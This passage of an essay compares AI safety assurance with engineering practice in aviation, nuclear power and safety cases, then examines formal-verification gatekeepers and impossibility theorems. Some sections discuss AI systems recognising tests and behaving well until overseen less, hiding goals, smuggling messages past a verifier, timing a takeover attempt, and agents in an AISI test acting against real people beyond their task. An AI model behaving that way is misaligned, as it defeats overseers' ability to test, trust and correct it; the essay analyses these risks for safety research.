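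Under a second rule, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Designers have to assume that any component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. The only exceptions are for faults so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss them, and a manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to argue for an exception.

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer could confirm the figure by test flying. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more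 than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, which came to 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The limit therefore applies to each way of failing, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA also warns that its numbers are not targets for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. If experience suggests that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough to satisfy the rule.

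To show that a design meets the limit, engineers first ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed. For the dangerous failures, they usually draw a fault tree. The tree starts at the top with the event they want to prevent, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and branches down through the combinations of faults that could cause it, and the causes of those faults, until it reaches components with known failure rates. If either of two faults could cause the event above them, the engineers add their probabilities, which is nearly right when both are small. If it takes both faults, and they are independent, the engineers multiply the probabilities.

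Multiplication is how a design built from ordinary parts reaches such tiny probabilities. Suppose that an aircraft has two channels for some vital function, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both happen in the same hour is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which is ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that 1 percent of failures hit both channels at once, perhaps because they share a power supply. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It would happen with a probability of

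0.01 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million

per hour, which is a thousand times worse than the first answer and a hundred times worse than the limit allows. Adding a third channel would not help if the same fault disabled that one too. To get back under one in a billion, the engineers would have to show that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 failures affect both channels.

A hidden failure can do as much harm. If the second channel can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed rises to about 1 in 100 by the end of that time. The chance of losing both channels in the next hour is then 1 in 10 million again.

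The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers look for equipment installed so close together that one leak could damage all of it, and for outside events such as a burst tyre or a bird strike. They also look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that would affect every channel in the same way.

Design mistakes don't have a failure rate that engineers can put in a fault tree. In a simple system, engineers can find them by testing everything it does, but a complex system, especially one that relies on software, can have more possible states than anyone could test. For such complex systems, the FAA accepts evidence about how the manufacturer developed them. The manufacturer writes down the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. This work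 must be more rigorous when a malfunction would do more harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the main software standard, DO-178C, as requiring documentation and traceability throughout the software's life so that regulators can audit it.

Dean Ball was right that aviation regulators do not ask for proof that an aircraft will never crash. But they require more than facts about its parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade. The manufacturer also has to work out how the whole aircraft could fail catastrophically and explain what in the design prevents it. That explanation is much closer than blade chemistry to what advocates mean by a control design.

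The calculations leave out the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics, which the FAA does not think anybody can yet calculate. It relies instead on specialists, simulators and tests to judge whether people will do what the design requires. It also excludes sabotage and other deliberate acts from the outside events that an analysis should cover.

### Reactors

Estimates of the annual risk of a nuclear accident range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, and they often refer to different events.

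The estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment, which extends the fault tree to a whole plant. Analysts start with an event that disrupts normal operation and trace what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, that its emergency generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and that operators fail to restore power in time in 1 of every 10 such cases. This sequence would damage the reactor core about once in 200,000 years (1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10). Analysts add up the frequencies of all the core-damaging sequences they can identify to get the core damage frequency. They can then estimate how often a damaged core would release radioactive material and how many people the release would harm.

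The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the frequency of core damage per reactor per year. Papers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) call it a "subsidiary goal". In 1996 the commission's advisers recommended making it a fundamental goal, but the staff wanted to put off the decision. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives a separate objective of 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, a big escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to get away.

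The stricter figure of 1 in a million was for a large release at any time. The commission proposed it only for further study, and in 1993 its staff concluded that they could not develop such a guideline as proposed (NRC, 1998). EDF Energy, which runs reactors in Britain, tells the public that "some events" at a nuclear plant have a chance of less than 1 in 10 million each year, but it does not present this as the chance of a meltdown.

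| Annual frequency per reactor | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Damage to the core | Subsidiary goal in the US |
| 1 in 100,000 | Large early release | Subsidiary objective in the US |
| 1 in 1 million | Large release at any time | Proposed in the US for study |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | "Some events" at a plant | Statement by a British operator |

These figures serve goals for people's health. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), a proposal to regulate AI along similar lines, explains that the risk of death from reactor accidents should stay below 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans face. It also says that reactor designs "must" show a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 years, which makes a subsidiary goal sound like a legal limit. Based on detailed studies of severe accidents, EPRI found that a plant that only just meets the subsidiary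 goals would still be well within the health goals.

US law requires a nuclear plant to give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" but sets no numerical limit for this test. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that the regulator has judged this mainly by whether plants comply with detailed rules. Those rules reflect long experience with large water-cooled reactors and may not suit newer designs. In 2026 the regulator added an optional licensing route, alongside the older ones, that relies more on risk analysis and less on detailed rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

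Even if each of the world's roughly 400 reactors had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, one of them would suffer core damage about every 25 years.

Much smaller numbers are hard to believe. A study of five American plants for the NRC warned readers to view core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 "with caution" because of remaining uncertainties in the method. It also reported that analysts and operators had discovered new types of failure since the first big assessment in the 1970s, including failed seals on coolant pumps and unexpected dependencies between systems. Experience had also revealed new ways to rescue a reactor. But an assessment can only include accidents that somebody has thought of. The same problem arises when someone uses a reactor figure to set a limit for extinction risk from AI, as Stuart Russell has done.

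At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. One natural disaster defeated several layers of protection at once, as in the example of the two aircraft channels. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide for the American regulator partly to answer doubts the accident raised about probabilistic risk assessment. Research that Kierans and colleagues cite puts some of the blame on people rather than on the method. It found that Japan's system of nuclear oversight had encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge", so serious problems persisted while the plants followed formal procedures.

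### Safety cases

British regulators ask for the safety argument itself, known as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. The *Nuclear Installations Act* brought together earlier laws on nuclear sites that year. Under guidance from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, inspectors must review an applicant's safety report before they can advise on a licence. Carmaking, healthcare and other industries later adopted the safety case, and AI companies have now done so too.

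A safety case has three parts: a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim might be that a reactor will shut down safely if a cooling pump fails. The argument might be that the reactor has two shutdown systems, that either would be enough, and that nothing could disable both. The evidence might include test records, fault trees and inspection reports. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it gives critics specific statements to challenge, most obviously the statement that nothing could disable both systems.

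Under a prescriptive system, the regulator writes the rules and the company shows that it has followed them. A safety case gives the company more freedom, because the regulator sets the goal and the company decides how to show that it has been met. This suits unusual designs that nobody has written rules for. But the company also writes the argument for its own product, so a lot depends on whether anyone challenges that argument.

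Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should begin when development begins and continue until the system goes out of use. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing. A company that starts its safety case after finishing the product has already made most of those decisions.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod shows how badly a safety case can go wrong. On 2 September 2006 one of these reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. The danger went back to design decisions made decades earlier, and the aircraft's safety case was supposed to find such dangers. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, described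 how the ministry had outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturers. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had any part in it, and very few knew it existed. When officials signed it off during a slide presentation, about 40 percent of the risks were still open or poorly dealt with, including the one that destroyed XV230.

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to an extract from the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. So the inquiry still thought the method could have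 saved the crew if anybody had used it to look for danger.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases and called the result "paper safety". The cases were written to argue that the equipment was safe, without asking what might make it unsafe. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones, and auditors checked that the process had been followed but not whether the argument was sound. A public inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard similar complaints several years before Nimrod XV230 was lost. ONR's *Safety cases*, the nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, now has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps that the Nimrod accident exposed.

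Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable", but wanted shorter ones, written in-house with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the new name. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of that "the system is safe", and should point out where more work is needed. To make that claim for the Nimrod, somebody would have had to explain what controlled the risk of fuel leaking onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system.

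## Where does the comparison with bridges and aircraft hold, and where does it fail?

Engineers judge a specific design in a specific use. A footbridge that is safe for walkers may collapse under a lorry. The Nimrod's safety case was badly done, but it at least covered a particular aircraft, with a known fuel pipe near a known hot one. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) applies the same principle to computers. It says that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so anyone who calls one dependable has to say which respects and conditions they mean. The claims "AI will be as safe as jets" and "AI cannot be controlled" both leave this out.

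The comparison also supports stating risk as a number, because other people can check a number and argue about whether it is low enough. When Anthropic's reviewers called the risk from its deployed models very low but not fully negligible, readers could not tell whether they meant the 2 in 10,000 chance of failure that American engineers accept for a bridge girder or something a thousand times smaller.

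The builder has to supply the evidence, because the builder chose the parts, ran the tests and can change the design. But the builder also wants to sell the product, so somebody else has to check the argument. Both points apply to an AI company as much as to Boeing, but the AI company runs into difficulties when it tries to produce the evidence.

### Nobody drew the plans

A bridge designer chooses every girder and can say what each one is for. AI developers choose a neural network's broad layout and its training material, and then an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the network's answers score well. No drawing shows what the individual numbers do. A fault tree for the network would require a list of its parts, what each part does and how often it fails, and no such list exists.

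Johnson and Butler, who studied flight computers at NASA, argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers can calculate the reliability of such a machine only if its designers planned for it, by limiting the number of parts that interact and keeping the interactions simple. Training an AI model sets no such limits and keeps any interaction that improves its score, however complicated.

Still, a network is easier to examine than most things that nobody designed. Physiologists worked out how the heart pumps without design drawings, even though they could not record the state of every cell, change one and run the same heartbeat again. Interpretability researchers can do the equivalent with a network. Nate Soares expects them to find "an incredible mess". In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicts that the reasoning needed to untangle it will also help to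 make AI more capable, so understanding networks better could bring superintelligence closer.

That is only a prediction, but one modest test of how far the field has got is whether people can fully explain GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, would be noticeably more hopeful if they could.

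Aviation also has one component without engineering drawings, the pilot, whose errors the FAA leaves out of its calculations. An AI company could likewise judge its model by tests and engineer the safeguards around it, such as the sealed computer, the limits on what the model can reach and the off switch, all of which engineers can draw. This is a good answer for any system too weak to get past those safeguards. For a superintelligence, the company would still have to show that they would hold.

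### Loads that nobody has measured

Bridge designers know roughly how heavy traffic gets because people have weighed a lot of it. The equivalent load on a general AI system is everything people might ask of it, in every situation where they might use it, and nobody has surveyed that range.

When engineers are unsure about a load, they usually make the structure stronger than it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this does not work for software. A beam that holds 240 tonnes will also hold 100, because steel gives way when the force on it gets too high. Software fails on particular combinations of events, which need not be extreme in any way an engineer could measure, so a program that handles a million hard cases may still fail on an easy one.

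*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a bug in a search routine in Java's standard library. The routine uses one of the first algorithms that students learn, and programmers relied on it for nine years before anyone found the bug. The bug appeared only on very large lists, so the routine's success on shorter ones gave no sign of it.

Barnett and colleagues would point out that trained systems cope with unfamiliar situations much better than ordinary programs do, and that millions of people test this every day. That is evidence about how the systems handle current uses. But a system that could overpower its operators would be in a situation that no chatbot has met, and people tend to give more capable systems more to do. Bridges also carry heavier traffic over the years, but a highway authority can weigh the lorries and set a weight limit.

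A company could limit an AI system to a narrow job, much as a sign limits the weight allowed on a bridge. Someone could write a decent safety case for an AI that only proposes the shapes of proteins, since the inputs are known and a laboratory can check the outputs. But the companies want to build systems that do nearly everything.

### How much testing would be enough?

Even if engineers can't read the design or list the loads, they can still run the system and count the failures. This works well for demonstrating moderate levels of safety but very badly for extreme ones.

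Suppose that we want 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems. If the true rate were exactly one in a billion, the chance of seeing no failure in *t* hours would be e^(−t/1,000,000,000). To rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence, we have to test until this chance falls to 5 percent:

t = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours.

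Testing one system day and night would take about 340,000 years, and longer if it failed even once. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours, the same formula requires only 30,000 hours of testing, which a company could do in an afternoon by running 10,000 copies for three hours each.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, did a similar calculation for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

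They also asked whether iterative refinement would help. This means making a technology safe by building, testing, failing and correcting over many rounds, which is what LeCun has in mind when he talks about turbojets. In data from one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first correction to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but the last bug would be so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, and each one after that takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

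A perfect record is therefore worth less than it seems. For somebody who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for *t₀* hours without failing, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a billion hours without failing has only an even chance of running for a billion more without failing, and one that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million.

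Aircraft designers multiply the failure rates of separate channels, but this works much less well for mistakes in software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. A company that uses several AI models to check each other should expect the same problem, especially if it trained them on much the same text.

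AI developers do have one advantage over aircraft makers, because copying a model costs almost nothing. A million copies could complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. Revisiting their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. They now doubted whether the tests would be set up properly and whether the testers could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Telling them apart is much harder when the system understands the subject better than the testers do.

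It would also be unfair to ask AI companies for a proof that aviation has never produced. Littlewood and Strigini summarized the official position on aircraft software roughly as saying that the chance of failure must be very low, but since nobody can prove that it is, regulators will accept some other, insufficient method. (They admit that some people called this a caricature.) Aircraft software has a very good record anyway, but its makers write down what it has to do, keep the critical parts simple and change as little as they can between versions. An AI company that cannot show by testing that its system's failure rate is low enough would need some substitute for those practices, and training does not provide one.

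### Tests that a system can recognise

A girder behaves the same way in a testing machine as in a bridge, but a capable AI system might behave differently during a test because it may be able to recognize one. If it has goals that its developers would remove, it has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Established engineering offers little help with this problem, since the FAA's analyses leave out sabotage.

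*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Barak is more hopeful. He points out that deceiving people is a task like any other, and that AI systems do not become perfect at a task overnight. For a hostile system to go unnoticed, it and all its predecessors would have to hide their intentions every time while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks it much more likely that clumsy deceivers will come first and people will catch them. He and his colleagues have already seen some covert behaviour in existing models.

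One of his co-authors on that research disagreed with him in the same discussion. As models get better at recognising tests, and companies train them not to do whatever the last test caught, the co-author expects observed misbehaviour to fall to zero, which would look like progress. But it would fall whether the models were improving or learning to hide, so the decline should reassure us only if testers can find misbehaviour that a model is trying to conceal. One way to test this is to secretly train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether a separate team can find it.

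### The first critical try

Iterative refinement also needs people to survive each failure and learn from it. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air and killed 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal split. The test showed that metal fatigue was the cause, and designers of later jets allowed for it. Thousands of people died in the accidents that taught such lessons, as TIME's editors mentioned, but each crash left nearly everyone in the world alive to use what investigators found.

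Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that superintelligence would not allow this, because failure on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. He does not think the problem is insoluble. Given a century and as many retries as they needed, he thinks people could solve it. The gap between "before" and "after" in his book with Soares, which an AI crosses once it could kill everyone, is a fuller version of the same argument. In outline:

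1. Engineers can safely learn from failures only before the gap.
2. After the gap, a misaligned system would have a realistic chance of taking over, which no earlier system had.
3. That difference could change how the system behaves.
4. So whatever engineers learned before the gap has to work the first time under conditions they could not test.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the third step with a co-worker called Bob. You are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him pretend dictator of your town to see whether he abuses the job. He behaves perfectly, but you learn little from this, because the townspeople could still beat him up and remove him, and a real dictator with an army would not have that worry. You could try to fool Bob into believing he already had the army, but then you would be relying on an untested theory of what Bob believes and how power would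 change him.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time. The builders of space probes have to, since nobody can go and fix a probe after launch. But those engineers have well-tested theories of how rockets and orbits behave, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI has nothing comparable.

Yudkowsky argues, correctly, that however slowly AI improves, at some stage it passes from failures that people can learn from to the stage where "failure kills the observer", and the lessons from the earlier failures still have to apply there. Critics often reply that AI improves gradually, so there will be no sudden jump, but gradual progress does not make that transition any safer.

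But the argument shows only that conditions will change, as they always do. Another participant in the discussion of Barak's essay pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that failure is *likely*, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that the change matters, which their second step is supposed to do. That step works only if the system already has goals that would lead it to take over when it could. If training has given it no such goals, gaining the opportunity would not make it take over, just as most people do not start stealing when the shopkeeper leaves the room.

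Paul Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky switches between claiming that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can learn nothing about it beforehand. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* includes this complaint among several like it. The second claim is plainly too strong, and the version with Bob does not need it. The important question is how much of what people learn beforehand carries over to the first critical try.

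The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) defines the critical moment as the first time that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. That moment never comes if people never let any AI, or any group of AIs, get that much power. Carlsmith also notes that astronauts landed on the Moon at the first attempt. They could do it because NASA had practised in safer settings that were similar enough. Two months before the landing, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the same type of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back.

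Barak thinks superintelligence will have many equivalents of Apollo 10. In his version of the story, the first generation of Bobs does an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and eventually a Bob becomes mayor of a real town, then governor of a province. If something is wrong with the Bobs, he expects many failures of increasing size well before any Bob could seize the country. He does not say that people will respond properly. If it ends in disaster, he thinks it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

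Iterative refinement has already worked on a small scale as LeCun says it should. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access, began to monitor them in real time and redesigned the tests. By October it could resume most of the tests. But the institute had corrected the agents' containment, not the agents themselves, and containment is the sort of protection that a much more capable system is most likely to defeat.

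A commenter on Barak's essay used a simple model to show how the warnings might fail to come. In the model, an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once it believes the chance has reached 23 percent. For 22 days nothing happens and everybody relaxes. The company could try to provoke an early attempt by tricking the AI into thinking its chance is five points higher than it is. The AI would then try on day 18, and the company would learn something valuable at an 18 percent risk of losing everything.

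Barak replied that this treats AI as a single agent. With many copies, some might give themselves away. If each of 50 copies had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 92 percent. But that figure holds only if the copies slip up independently. Copies of one model have the same weights and may well make the same decision for the same reasons, so they are like two aircraft channels that share a power supply. Models from rival companies would be better checks on each other.

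Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, told Barak he would be reassured if he expected AI systems to take over their own company's data centre, or win its leaders' trust by deceit, and get caught several times before one could succeed. He would then think that people had several chances to learn. He does not expect this, because he thinks progress will be too fast. Whether such failures will come first is a better question than whether progress is "continuous". A long middle stage with failures that resemble the final one would provide good practice, but a short stage, or one in which only the careless systems get caught, would not.

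Even a long run of successes would leave a substantial risk. Littlewood and Strigini ask how far we should trust a development method that has worked every time so far. Starting from complete ignorance, after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that it will work next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

If a method of alignment had worked on ten generations of AI in a row, Laplace's rule of succession would give it an 11/12 chance of working on the next, leaving about an 8 percent chance of failure. Getting that down to 1 in 1,000 would take 998 successes in a row. The rule also assumes that the next system is the same sort of thing as the others, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Someone who understood *why* the method worked could reasonably be much more confident, which is how NASA could trust a lander that had never landed.

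### What a calculated risk is worth

Suppose that a company did understand its system well enough to calculate the risk, and published an argument that the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion. Ord and colleagues explain why nobody should simply adopt that figure. It is the chance of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. To get the real chance, we also have to allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

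P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and that if there is one, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. Then

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/100 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000.

The real risk is about 10,000 times the company's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change even if the company had calculated a risk of zero.

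| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance, when the argument gives 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Ord and colleagues were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, because some people feared that its particle collisions might destroy the Earth. They think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in a paper's argument is, if anything, optimistic. One analysis of medical journals estimated that editors would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

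A mistake in a bridge's design usually has only a small chance of making it collapse, because the steel is stronger than it needs to be and the girders share their loads. LeCun and MIRI disagree most about how likely a mistake in designing superintelligence is to end in disaster. LeCun expects people to notice the mistake and correct it, while MIRI expects it to kill everyone. To persuade both, a company would have to explain what happens if its main argument is wrong, as well as why it is right.

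A second argument would help if it were independent of the first. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of both being flawed would be 1 in a million. But if both assume that the system is not hiding anything, an error in that assumption could invalidate both.

The formula also lowers the estimates of people who are nearly certain of doom. Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that his argument is flawed, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability drops to about 91 percent. To stay above 99 percent, the chance of a flaw could be little more than 1 percent. Ord and colleagues report that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time when they give a drug, and calculating a dose is much simpler than Yampolskiy's argument.

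## Could control of a superintelligence be proved before it is built?

A formal proof would address part of the problem that Ord and colleagues raised about flawed arguments, because a computer can check every step, making a slip in the reasoning very unlikely. But the computer can't check whether the assumptions hold in the real world or whether people have proved the right thing. Meeting the strictest version of the demand for a control design would require such a proof and good reasons to accept its assumptions. Two proposals have roughly this goal.

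### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun's hard-wired objectives belong to a design he calls objective-driven AI. The machine would plan before it acted, in a loop:

1. It estimates the current state of the world from its sensors.
2. It imagines a series of actions and uses its world model to predict what they would lead to.
3. It gives the predicted result a cost, which is low if the task gets done.
4. It rejects any plan that would break one of the guardrails its designers built in.
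5. It searches for the cheapest remaining plan, takes the first step and starts again.

In symbols, the machine chooses its actions to

minimise C(s₁, …, sₙ), subject to Gᵢ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i* and every time *t*,

where sₜ is the predicted state at time *t*, C is the cost, and Gᵢ is above zero whenever guardrail *i* is broken. The machine obeys its guardrails "by construction", as LeCun put it to TIME, only if they are strict limits. If the designers add them to the cost as penalties instead, a big enough gain on the task can outweigh them.

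Even strict limits apply only to what the machine predicts. Suppose its world model is very good and wrongly passes only 1 in 10,000 harmful plans. A planner that considers a million harmful plans will still find about 100 that seem to break no guardrail. If one of these scores better than every safe plan, the planner will choose it. A more powerful planner considers more plans and so finds more of the model's mistakes. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, Yu (2026) likewise warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe.

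### A gatekeeper that checks proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, proposed a family of designs that don't rely on the AI to police itself. The designs have three components: a world model, a specification (an exact statement of what the system must and must not do) and a verifier. In the version closest to a control design, the AI proposes an action and supplies a proof that, according to the world model, the action meets the specification. The verifier blocks the action if the proof fails. A monitor also compares the model's predictions with what actually happens, and hands over to a simpler backup system if they diverge.

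The AI can be as hard to understand as today's networks. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but checking one takes only a few hundred lines of code, which people can read.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
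| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated attacks that look for failures | A proof short enough for people to read |

A clever AI might still do harm through its choice among several permitted answers, for example by hiding a message in the answer it picks. Nora Ammann, another of the authors, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the AI should also have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or stay silent, so it could convey almost no hidden information.

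### What people had built by 2026

*Safeguarded AI* describes the main attempt to build this, a £59 million programme from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA originally wanted to show powerful AI doing valuable work behind a gatekeeper, and so persuade the world to release such AI only behind one.

The plan changed in November 2025. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than he expected. He had meant to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, but now thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities needed. The programme moved £18 million from that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann took over as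 director and set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

By mid-2026 the programme was developing tools and had some early applications. This work is worthwhile, but it is still far from a gatekeeper for a superintelligence. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA was also inviting teams to find out which security-critical systems they could now verify with AI's help.

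Work on world models is at a similar stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guaranteed by design as a research goal and notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents verifiable learned models as a vision, with some early supporting results.

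Ammann doesn't claim that the approach would control a superintelligence, so it doesn't give sceptics the proven design they ask for. In her reply to critics, she says it is meant for AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but can't discover and exploit new physics by thought and simulation alone. She recommends it for electricity grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because nobody could formally specify what is safe to say.

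### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some advocates think finding one is mathematically impossible. Their argument starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

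Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2021, applied this to harm:

1. Suppose that a checker can always tell whether a given program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, harms people.
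3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. So the checker could solve the halting problem by examining the new program. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so there is no such checker.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general: for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

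*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe will stay closed forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote. A gatekeeper watching the program can catch it opening the safe, but can't establish by watching that it never will.

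These theorems are correct, but they are about judging *every* program. We can easily prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will not open a safe. A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly, because it can refuse anything that comes without a proof of safety. It will then refuse some safe programs, so the theorems limit a gatekeeper's usefulness but not its safety. Pérez-Acle makes much the same point. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

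Engineers already prove properties of substantial programs. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and its author proved that the translation preserves the code's meaning. Proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, show that it meets its specification. Ammann reports that verified components, including seL4, withstood expert attackers' attempts to break into real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

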